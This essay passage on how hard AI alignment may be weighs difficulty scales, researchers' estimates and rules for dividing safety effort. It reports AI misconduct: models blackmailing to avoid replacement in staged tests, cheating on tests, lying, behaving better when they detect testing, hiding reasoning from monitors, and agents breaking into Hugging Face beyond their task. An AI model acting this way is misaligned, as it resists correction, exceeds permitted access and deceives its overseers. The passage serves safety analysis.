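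In the model of unknown difficulty, these results affect the probability we should assign to a solution existing. If the goal is a guarantee for every possible system, that probability should be zero. There is much less reason to lower it if the goal is one system that is safe enough, because none of the theorems is about that goal.

### Two scales of difficulty

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a widely used scale of how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe. It has five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Making steam engines safe took a long series of practical improvements. The Apollo programme needed the same sort of engineering as a national effort. Mathematicians do not yet know what kind of idea would settle P versus NP, so extra money might not bring an answer much closer. Olah argued that people should keep the whole range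 of possibilities open, and saw research as a way to make success likely at one level of difficulty after another.

Sammy Martin expanded it in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which defines each level by the technique that would be just sufficient to align AI powerful enough to transform society.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: the AI follows the common-sense meaning of its instructions |
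| 2 | Training on people's ratings of its answers |
| 3 | Adding ratings from another AI, to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | AI tools that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Aligned AI that researches better ways to supervise |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects the AI's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems in containment |
| 8 | A theory worked out in advance, because experiments would be unsafe or too late |
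| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

Levels 4 and above in the table assume that an AI that earns perfect ratings from people has probably learned to please them instead of learning the goal they had in mind. Levels 8 and above also assume that AI systems at some point become much more capable and strategic very suddenly, and that earlier methods then stop working on them. Martin's levels are ranks, so the step from 7 to 8 may be far larger than the step from 2 to 3. When he wrote, developers were using techniques between levels 2 and 3 on their leading models.

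The right level also depends on what the aligned AI is for. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes two senses in which a technique can work "well enough". It may have to keep working however intelligent the system becomes, or it may only have to align a system that can then reduce the remaining danger, for example by doing safety research. Two people who agree on every technical fact could therefore place the problem at different levels, such as level 8 for someone who wants a method for all future systems and level 4 for someone who wants a reliable research assistant.

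### The work so far, in person-years

Olah's marks have no units. One attempt to supply them, from early 2026, compares the person-years of work behind each.

| Field | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million | From the first rocket theory |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000, unfinished | Since 1971 |
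| AI safety | 3,600–27,000, unfinished | Since 2001 |

These figures are rough estimates from chatbots. Their lowest range for AI safety was 3,500–7,900 person-years and their highest was 12,000–26,000, which do not overlap. The range in the table runs from the lowest figure to the highest, with a little added for research on how neural networks learn.

The comparison's author asked what the other fields looked like after the same amount of work. If the low figure is right, AI safety is where steam-engine safety was in about 1870, when engineers had good safety valves but most of the detailed work lay ahead. If the high figure is right, the work should be nearly finished, but hardly anyone in the field thinks it is. The author therefore doubts that the problem is as easy as making steam engines safe, but also doubts that it is as large as Apollo, and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done.

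Suppose, in the box model, that a solution exists and would take at most the 3.5 million person-years that went into rocketry. If researchers have already done 3,600 person-years without success, doubling the work has about a 10% chance of success. If they have done 27,000, the chance is about 14%. So the chatbots' wide disagreement has little effect on the chance that the next doubling succeeds. But it greatly affects the chance that the problem is only as hard as the steam engine. The chance that a total of 30,000 person-years will be enough is about 31% with the low figure and 2% with the high one.

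P versus NP has so far taken less labour than steam-engine safety, although it sits two marks higher on Olah's scale. The upper part of the scale therefore measures how far people can speed up a solution by paying for more labour, not how much labour the solution takes. A count of person-years also leaves out what engineers learned from two centuries of boiler explosions.

### Where researchers place the problem

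Two researchers who both think fairly well of current AI disagree mainly about how many accidents people can withstand. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that one of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and correct their mistakes because models are expensive to train and progress is smooth, so no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

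Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment methods, replied that a misaligned model would not need such an advantage. Developers will probably use each model to help design the next, so a model with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successor and put off seizing power.

In November 2025 Hubinger judged today's models to be well aligned on the whole, but thought it still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme. He was somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thought it could come close. His view rests on difficulties that nobody has yet had to face. People can still read what a model has done and judge whether it is acceptable, but they won't be able to once the work is too complicated for them to follow. The misaligned models found so far were mostly detected because they wrote out their bad intentions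 in their reasoning, and more capable models may hide theirs. Companies have also done little training on long-term goals such as running a profitable business, and such training would reward a model for gathering money and influence. He put the chance that any one of these difficulties leads to catastrophe below 50%.

He had also become less worried that learning to predict text would by itself produce a model with coherent bad goals. He once put the chance at 5–10%, but he lowered it to 1–5% after years of larger models without that result.

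Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the same company, is more optimistic. His *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, says the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but he argues that people don't have to do it directly. They only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Human researchers can read and understand such an AI's work, because it is their own field. And if humans could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI of equal ability could too.

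The last step depends on time. A human-level researcher can find whatever humans could find, but humans might need fifty years, and Leike himself warns that automated research may make AI more capable so quickly that little time remains. The plan also requires somebody to notice the AI's mistakes. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

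In the same month, a critic of Hubinger's argued that people could fail at alignment even if its difficulty were only at the steam-engine mark. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, apparently without proper brakes, and is said to have driven it into a wall. Earlier steam engines were stationary water pumps and hadn't needed brakes. A comparable oversight in the first superintelligence could kill everyone. The critic would put the chance of extinction at about 10% even if alignment turned out to be easy and methods tested on weaker systems carried over to stronger ones, and thinks the problem is probably harder than that.

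People who expect failure often think that a solution exists. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if it had 200 years and no penalty for failed attempts. Yudkowsky doubts that the problem will be solved in time, so MIRI, his institute, wants development to stop until it is. Yampolskiy doubts that it can be solved even in principle, in which case more time would only postpone the harm.

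*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, another Carlsmith essay, says it is "disturbingly plausible that this problem is extremely hard" and that working on it would still be worthwhile if it is.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Most of the good news concerns how models behave in tests. Early in 2025, several new models behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. In staged scenarios, most such models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo about it, but in *Alignment is not solved* he says the memo has not held up well.

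His main evidence is automated auditing. One AI tries to make the model under test misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people. A second AI then grades the record. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Simple changes to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which includes the blackmail.

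A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Leike's colleagues found and removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more likely to treat its situation as a test. The finished model was both less likely to do this and better behaved, so he thinks the effect is small compared with the progress. He does not claim to know whether this is true of other companies' models. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) showing that the effect can be real. Models trained on texts about how safety tests work refused harmful requests more often on the tests.

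It is less clear how much any of this applies to superintelligence. Leike writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can understand what the models produce. Suppose someone initially thought alignment was equally likely to be as hard as the steam engine or as hard as Apollo, and would have expected the improvements of 2025 with 90% probability in the first case and 60% in the second. Seeing those improvements should raise their probability for the steam engine from 50% to 60%. To move much further, they would have to think that an Apollo-sized problem would already have become apparent, and Hubinger argues that it would not have.

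Results on supervision bear more directly on the hard part, and they are mixed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of using AI to supervise stronger AI have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many things will start to fail once models are far beyond human ability. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on supervising difficult tasks without clear right answers, such as choosing a promising line of research, and made little progress. Großmann adds that monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, but that training the model against the monitor can teach it to hide the misbehaviour.

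In July 2026 a failure occurred outside the staged scenarios, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which called this a misalignment incident. The agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

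The incident is evidence against the hope that better audit scores would soon mean reliable behaviour everywhere. It also fits Garriga-Alonso's picture in one respect, because people survived the failure and could study it. It fits Hubinger's picture too, because the agent wrote down its reasoning where investigators could find it. People could learn much more about the hard version of the problem from an incident in which the agents kept quiet, but they would be less likely to find out that it had happened.

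*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers an interpretation that fits most of this evidence. More capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but alignment has not improved fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. For example, a model that makes half as many serious mistakes is not safer overall if people trust it with ten times as much.

Individual estimates of the danger still differ widely. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody made further progress on alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The two men's estimates are for different outcomes, and neither is based on a record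 of similar events.

Dalrymple's estimate still limits the probability of the effort-dependent case to 8%. If the risk would be 5–8% without more progress on alignment, further progress can't remove more than that. The 8% limit is close to the 10% probability that made the drains above the town worth a tenth of everything at stake.

Greenblatt describes the risk from misalignment as "very elastic to how much people try", and has written that political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring it down to 7%. Stuart Russell also believes that safe AI is possible, but he expects companies to build it only if regulation forces them to, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors.

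## Choosing which possibilities to plan for, and when to change course

Someone who thinks a problem is probably unsolvable still has to decide what to work on. A common answer is to act as if the problem is solvable and plan only for that case. If it is solvable, the effort may succeed, and if it isn't, nothing would have helped. The old dilemma starts from the same two cases but concludes that the effort should be abandoned.

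### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, takes a strategy of this kind from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An "out" is a way of winning that a losing player still has. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one particular card from the 20 left in her deck. She should make the move that wins if she draws it, because every other move is certain to lose. She can do this while believing that she has only a 5% chance of drawing the card.

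Ladish was replying to "Death with Dignity", an essay Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and that people should aim to raise the log odds of human survival. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the log odds, so going from a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.2% raises the log odds about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

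The scale's purpose is largely psychological. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of doing whatever has the best chance. Counting log odds gives them visible progress to aim for. For one person choosing between options at one time, it also leads to the right choice, because the option with the highest log odds of survival also has the highest probability of survival.

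It is a poor guide to how much an effort is worth, since the second of those two improvements adds about 170 times as much to the chance of survival as the first. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his own life, writing that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, where the same effort raises the probability more.

Ladish thought that he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy under different names. They agree on more than their titles suggest, including how the strategy can go wrong.

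### How comforting assumptions add up

Yudkowsky imagined someone whose clever scheme for saving the world is almost certain to fail. This person reasons that everyone is doomed if it does, so they may as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky's main practical objection was that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They reason the same way about the next unwelcome fact, and soon they are planning for a world that is very unlikely to exist.

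Suppose a researcher assumes that AI progress will slow down, that rival companies will share their safety methods, and that today's methods will still work on much stronger systems. If each assumption has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, a plan that needs all three has at most a 12.5% chance of success. A plan that needs none of them and has a 20% chance is better, but the researcher will choose the first plan because they wrongly treat its success as certain. The loss from this mistake is smaller if the assumptions tend to be true together, as they might if slower progress also made companies more willing to cooperate.

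Yudkowsky also objected that schemes that look as if they might work in an untested field usually fail, and that desperate ones often do harm or use up resources. He thought that if help came, it would probably come from somewhere unexpected, so only people who had kept an accurate view of their position would be able to use it.

Ladish also warns against betting on a particular unlikely scheme, but he distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must go right for anyone to survive. In the example, if every successful plan needed the same three conditions, the 12.5% limit would apply to all of them, so it would be no reason to prefer one to another. Someone who raised the chance of one condition from 50% to 60% would raise the overall chance from 12.5% to 15%. So people can work on one necessary part of a solution even if they think the other parts will probably fail. Before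 relying on an assumption, they should ask whether every successful plan needs it or only their own.

The card player also has the advantage of being able to count the cards. Suppose she has misjudged her opponent, and careful defence has a 10% chance of winning after all. Defending is then better than preparing for a card with a 5% chance of coming. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a new technology might turn out, so people who feel sure that everything outside their favourite scenario is hopeless may be making the same mistake. Ladish accepts that looking for outs might take most of a person's time.

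A researcher working on the hard version of alignment made a related complaint about colleagues who had begun to assume that the problem was easy because otherwise they were doomed. The researcher thought they should instead multiply the probability that alignment is hard by what work on the hard version could achieve, do the same for the easy version, and compare the results. The researcher estimated that the hard version was likely enough, and the plan for it workable enough, to justify continuing.

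### Weighting each scenario

That comparison gives a general rule. The next unit of effort should go to the scenario where its expected benefit is largest, meaning the scenario's probability multiplied by how much the extra effort would achieve there. Applying this rule doesn't change the probabilities.

Suppose a funder thinks a problem may be easy, moderately hard or very hard. For each scenario, the funder estimates how many percentage points a unit of effort would add to the chance of success if it went to the work best suited to that scenario.

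| Scenario | Probability | Points added if the scenario is true | Expected points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Middling | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Very hard | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 |

Effort adds little in the easy scenario, where people would probably succeed without it, or in the very hard one, where they would probably fail even with it. The next unit of effort should go to the middling scenario, where it is worth about 13 times as much as in the easy one and 27 times as much as in the very hard one.

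The funder should still think there is a 60% chance that the middling scenario is false. Someone who forgot this would expect the unit to add a full point, overvaluing it by a factor of 2.5, and might make mistakes in other decisions too. A company can sensibly aim its research at the middling scenario, but when it decides whether to release a powerful system, it has to consider the 30% chance that nobody can make the system safe.

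The rule explains what is right about playing to outs. A pessimist might put the very hard scenario at 90%, the middling one at 7% and the easy one at 3%. If effort has the same effects as before, a unit of it would add 0.07 points in the middling scenario and 0.045 in the very hard one. The pessimist, too, should therefore work on the middling scenario, without pretending it is likely. The very hard scenario takes priority only when it is more than 20 times as likely as the middling one.

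Other estimates can support the researcher's choice to stay with the hard version. If alignment had a 70% chance of being very hard, and a promising plan would add 0.5 points in that case, the expected gain would be 0.35 points. Work on the easy scenario, which has the remaining 30% chance, would add only 0.03 points in expectation. The card player also fits the rule, since none of her moves helps unless her card comes.

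The low figure for the very hard scenario assumes that people spend the effort looking for a solution. They might do much better by trying to avoid the harm, for example by persuading governments to ban the dangerous system. If a unit of that work added 1 point in the very hard scenario, the expected value would rise from 0.015 to 0.30 points, not far below the 0.40 for research on the middling scenario.

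### Dividing a large budget

A funder with a large budget also has to decide how to divide it, because each extra researcher usually adds less than the one before. One proposal in alignment is to divide the work in proportion to how likely each possibility is. Someone who is 75% sure that alignment is hard would want 75% of the field's labour to go to the hard version of the problem, with some adjustment for deadlines and each researcher's strengths.

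Proportional division is exactly right under one condition. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of scenario *i*, *e*ᵢ the effort that goes to it, and *E* the total effort. Suppose that in each scenario the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, and equally steeply:

chance of success in scenario *i* = *a*ᵢ + *b* ln *e*ᵢ

The slope *b* must be the same in every scenario, though the starting level *a*ᵢ can differ. One more unit of effort on scenario *i* then adds about *p*ᵢ*b*/*e*ᵢ to the overall chance of success. If this gain is larger for one scenario than for another, the funder can do better by moving effort to it. The best division therefore makes *p*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ equal for all scenarios, and since the probabilities add up to 1, *e*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*E*. With 100 researchers and scenario probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the funder should assign 30, 40 and 30 researchers respectively.

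If the slopes differ, effort should be proportional to probability multiplied by slope. If all three scenarios in the funder's table have received the same amount of work so far, their slopes are in the ratio 0.1 to 1 to 0.05. The best division of effort is then about 7%, 90% and 3%, compared with 30%, 40% and 30% if it were based on probability alone.

The box model of difficulty gives some support for logarithmic returns, but only between the least and the most effort that could plausibly be enough. Scenarios have equal slopes only if their ranges cover the same number of doublings. Effort below the minimum achieves nothing, so proportional division can fail completely. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely and each needs at least 60 researchers, but only 100 are available. Assigning 50 to each gives no chance of success, while assigning 60 or more to one gives a 50% chance.

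It also fails when returns don't diminish. If a large pack of cards is 75% red and 25% blue, someone who guesses red for 75% of the draws and blue for the rest will be right about 62.5% of the time, while someone who always guesses red will be right about 75% of the time.

Proportional division is still a reasonable starting point for people who expect diminishing returns and cannot tell which slope is steeper, but they should apply it to the whole field. If others have already put far more than its proportional share into the easy scenario, a new funder may do best to put everything into the other scenarios.

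### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applied similar reasoning to a real research programme. The company thought making advanced AI safe might be anything from very easy to impossible, and it divided that range into three parts.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely sufficient, and misuse and economic disruption are the main risks | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with the wider risks |
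| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI | Gather evidence that safety techniques cannot work, and raise the alarm |

Anthropic called its plan a "portfolio approach". It expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios, which also have most of the value in the funder's table. It wanted better techniques for making systems safe and better ways of telling how safe they are. In a pessimistic scenario, the techniques would fail, and the measurements would help convince other people of that.

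A single project can be useful in several scenarios, so its expected gain is the sum of its gains in each, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a way of measuring safety would add 0.3 points in the easy scenario, 0.7 in the middling one and 0.6 in the very hard one. With the funder's probabilities, its expected gain would be 0.55 points, compared with 0.40 for research that helps only in the middling scenario.

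Trying to reduce a risk can also do harm in some scenarios. Anthropic argued that it had to work with the largest models because many serious problems might appear only in them, but it accepted that this work could speed up dangerous technology. One critic replied that building such models is fine if alignment is easy but very risky if it is nearly impossible. The critic also feared that a company so uncertain about the difficulty of alignment could answer any objection by appealing to a different scenario.

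Writing down numerical estimates makes that kind of evasion harder, because a company would have to defend all of them at once. An Anthropic researcher said at the time that opinions in the company averaged out to roughly equal odds for the three scenarios. Suppose that building a larger model would add 0.5 points in the intermediate scenario, subtract 0.8 in the pessimistic one and change nothing in the optimistic one. At equal odds, the expected effect is a loss of 0.1 points. These effects are invented, and smaller harm or larger benefits could reverse the result.

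The same researcher said in 2023 that hardly any evidence favoured one scenario over another. More evidence exists now, though it mostly concerns the easier scenarios. According to Transformer, leading AI scientists were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values. Training on huge amounts of human writing has since given models a good grasp of them, which removes one reason to expect the problem to be very hard.

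In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger revisited the dangers he had assessed at the start of 2024. He now considers the danger from learning to predict text less likely. In 2024 he had also put a 10–15% chance on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, accidentally favouring a misaligned character and leading to catastrophe, and a 20–25% chance on training on long-term tasks leading to catastrophe. He gave no new figures for these two dangers, which he thought developers had hardly faced in their difficult forms.

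Some people doubt even the favourable view of current models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems barely seem to try at tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. If better supervision can fix this, as it might, the problem fits the intermediate scenario. But it is still a reason not to rely on scores from tasks that are easy to check.

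Much of this evidence does not change the funder's choice. If it moved 10 percentage points of probability from the very hard scenario to the easy one, the middling scenario would still have a 40% chance, and work on that scenario would still be the best use of the next unit.

### When finding out is better than working

Sometimes a funder should first try to learn which scenario is true. Suppose the funder has ten units of effort and, for simplicity, each unit adds as much as the last. Putting all ten into the middling scenario adds 4 points to the expected chance of success. A study that uses one unit and identifies the true scenario with certainty would leave nine units for the work best suited to that scenario. The expected gain would be 9 × (0.03 + 0.40 + 0.015), which is also about 4 points.

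The study is worth so little because the funder can achieve hardly anything in the other two scenarios, even after identifying them. Suppose the funder could also campaign to stop the dangerous technology, and each unit of campaigning adds 1 point if the problem is very hard and nothing otherwise. Without the study, research on the middling scenario is still the best choice, at 0.40 points a unit against 0.30 for campaigning. With the study, the expected gain rises to 9 × (0.03 + 0.40 + 0.30), or about 6.6 points. It would be worth spending up to 4.5 of the ten units on this study.

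An imperfect study can be worthwhile too. If it could only report "very hard" or "not very hard", and was right 80% of the time in each case, the funder would campaign after a report of "very hard" and do research after a report of "not very hard". The expected gain would be about 5 points.

A study is useless if its result would be the same whichever scenario is true. This is a serious problem for alignment because, as Anthropic pointed out, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If they do, a good score on an ordinary safety test would be about equally likely in either case. To be useful, a study must also produce its result while people can still act on it.

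One writer on alignment strategy suggests measuring the difficulty of alignment as a ratio: the time people would take to build AGI if they waited until they were more than 95% confident it was safe, divided by the time they will take as things stand. A ratio of 1 would mean that ensuring safety adds no time. The writer thinks the leading companies put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.5, while many researchers at places such as MIRI put it at 2 or more, and that people may be able to settle this disagreement long before they solve alignment.

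That is plausible, because an experiment can expose a problem without fixing it. Researchers who study "model organisms" deliberately produce misalignment in a model to see how easily it appears and which remedies work. A method that takes less effort is to solve the easy parts of a problem first and see how quickly the work goes. But steady progress on the easy parts is weak evidence about the whole problem if one missing idea blocks the rest.

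### When failure could mean two things

People also learn how hard a problem is by trying to solve it. The economist Nicholas Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies what they should do when a failure might mean either that they chose a bad approach or that the problem is hard. His model has these assumptions:

- The solver can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new approach.
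- Each approach is valid with the same probability, independently of the others. A flawed approach never works.
- The whole problem is either easy or hard. A valid approach produces a solution at a higher average rate if the problem is easy.
- The solver has one unit of effort at each moment and can split it between approaches.
- Success is worth a fixed amount, and less the later it comes. Until then, the solver sees only that nothing has worked.

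First suppose the solver knows how hard the problem is. The longer an approach goes without success, the less likely it is to be valid, just as failed work makes it less likely that a solution exists. The best policy is to work on each approach up to a fixed limit, then abandon it for good if it hasn't worked and start another. The limit is higher when starting a new approach takes more effort, and lower when a valid approach would show results quickly.

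When solvers don't know how hard a problem is, they should sometimes return to approaches they abandoned. In Wu's example, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach works twice as fast on an easy problem as on a hard one. The solver should work on the first approach until time 1.06, work on the second until 2.12, and then divide their effort equally between the two until 2.25 before starting a third.

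Bayes' rule shows why. When the solver leaves the first approach, the chance that this approach is valid has fallen from 75% to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 60%. After the same amount of failed work on the second approach, the chance that the problem is hard is 69%. This makes it more likely that the first approach failed because the problem is hard, so the chance that it is valid rises to 43%, even though nobody has done any more work on it.

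A hard problem also makes every valid approach slower, so the first approach's expected rate of success falls by about 0.4%. But the expected rate for an untried approach falls by about 7%, and finding a new one takes effort, so going back to the first approach becomes relatively more attractive. As the solver tries more approaches, each one should get more effort before the solver looks for another.

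In the model, if hard problems are slow but still solvable, the solver should never stop looking for new approaches, even if they would not have started a problem they knew was hard. After failing for long enough with the same few approaches, the solver becomes convinced that those approaches are all flawed. A flawed approach would have failed on an easy problem too, so its failure is no evidence that the problem is hard. In the example, if the solver spent 5 units of effort on each of the first two approaches without success, the chance that the problem is hard would fall back from 69% to 51%. The problem was worth starting when that chance was 50%, so a new approach eventually becomes worth trying.

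If "hard" means impossible, the solver should stop looking after a certain number of approaches. People deciding whether to give up should therefore count the different approaches that have failed, as well as the effort put into them. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be possible or impossible, and each approach to a possible problem has a 10% chance of being valid. One clear failure raises the chance of impossibility only from 50% to 53%, however many years it took. Ten failures raise it to 74%, and forty to about 99%.

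The advice never to stop depends on the model's assumptions that only the search for new approaches has a cost and that the solver has nothing better to do. A solver who stops looking for new approaches therefore keeps working on the old ones, even when the problem may be impossible. A real laboratory pays salaries, and its researchers could work on something else, so it should stop when the expected gain from another year is less than it would cost or less than they could gain elsewhere.

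The model also has no deadline. Wu cites work by Carnehl and Schneider in which a deadline by itself can send people back to their first approach. The model also treats all approaches as equally promising at the start, but real ones differ. Wu notes that if researchers try the best ones first, they may have reason to return to an earlier approach even when they know how hard the problem is, because the remaining untried ideas are less promising.

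Researchers may also be slower to change course than their funders would like. In another part of the paper, an investor gives an entrepreneur a fixed share of the reward for success, and the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of finding new approaches. The entrepreneur then tries fewer approaches than would be best for both together. A funder who wants a field to explore widely could pay for new approaches before any of them succeeds.

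### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

People who have spent years on a plan can usually read any result as support for it. This is harder if they have written down beforehand what they expect to see in each scenario. *How difficult is AI alignment* does this with examples of what people should expect to observe at different levels of difficulty. The problems range from simple cheating for rewards to deception and "gradient hacking", in which a model interferes with its own training.

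Writing down the expected results also exposes the common mistake of counting good results as evidence while explaining away bad ones. If a good result would make people more confident, a bad one has to make them less confident, by enough that the average of the two new estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the current estimate. Suppose a company gives the easy scenario a 30% chance and is 90% sure that its next model will pass a safety test. If a pass would raise the 30% to 32%, a failure should lower it to 12%. A company that would stay at 30% after a failure can't justify raising its estimate after a pass.

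For alignment, a funder might choose signs such as these:

| Sign | What it would suggest | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| In experiments, models trained on long-term tasks seek power and hide it, and the usual remedies fail | The problem is harder than it looked | Move money from improving current methods to new approaches and to halting development |
| Tools that inspect a model's internal workings find bad intentions that its written reasoning concealed | Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence | Stop using test scores to justify releases |
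| Supervision works on tasks that the supervisors cannot check, in experiments where the organisers know the right answers | The problem is easier than it looked | Move money to misuse and other risks |
| An agreed number of quite different approaches fail | The problem may be unsolvable | Put more into avoiding, delaying or limiting the harm |

New evidence should change a plan only if it is strong enough to change which option is best. The funder choosing between research and campaigning should switch to campaigning when the very hard scenario, now 30% likely, becomes more likely than the middling one, now 40% likely. Evidence that is twice as likely in the very hard scenario as in the middling one would change the ratio of their probabilities from 30:40 to 60:40, so the funder should switch. Evidence that is only 1.2 times as likely would change it to 36:40, so the funder should continue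 with research. If switching is expensive, for example because staff would need a year of retraining, the funder should require stronger evidence.

Choosing the review date matters as much as choosing the sign to look for. If governments would need three years to agree on a halt and the harm could arrive in five, a sign that can appear only in the fourth year comes too late. People also need to decide what they will do if the evidence is still unclear on the review date. Anthropic's answer in 2023 was to keep acting as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until there was sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

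## How much to spend when the stakes are human survival

A council deciding about drains can find out what it would cost to rebuild the houses below the slope, but nobody has a comparable figure for human extinction. People who try to supply one often reach a number so large that it would justify any expense. But governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and that price gives a first answer to how much to spend, without appealing to future generations.

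### The price of a small cut in risk

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call that $10 million the group's value of a statistical life. They estimate actual values from surveys and from behaviour, such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

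The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average. That is worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life, or $4 trillion at the department's figure. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone can cut the risk at all, trying is still worth $340 billion. A $1 billion programme to make the full 0.1-point cut is worth funding if it has a better than 1 in 3,400 chance of working.

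The method is reliable only for small risks. Few people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death could pay at the same rate to avoid a 50% chance, which would take $5 million.

### What Shulman and Thornley would buy

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies the method to real policies. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. On those estimates, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

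Their list includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect all of it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then choose cautious figures at each step:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the cut saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
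2. At the lowest official value of $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays the whole cost now and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, still more than the cost. With the figures that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

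The weakest number is the figure of 0.1 points. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine thousands of worlds that all fit our present evidence, and claim that the policies would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it is a judgement, and the programme would fail their cautious test if the real figure were below about 0.06 points.

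The case for the pandemic measures is better supported because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. The pandemic measures also make up most of the total cost. Shulman and Thornley allow at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and at the cautious values that spending would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

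Cooperation between countries would justify more spending. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone at the cautious values, but a group of countries could share the cost, and all of them would benefit.

### Jones's model

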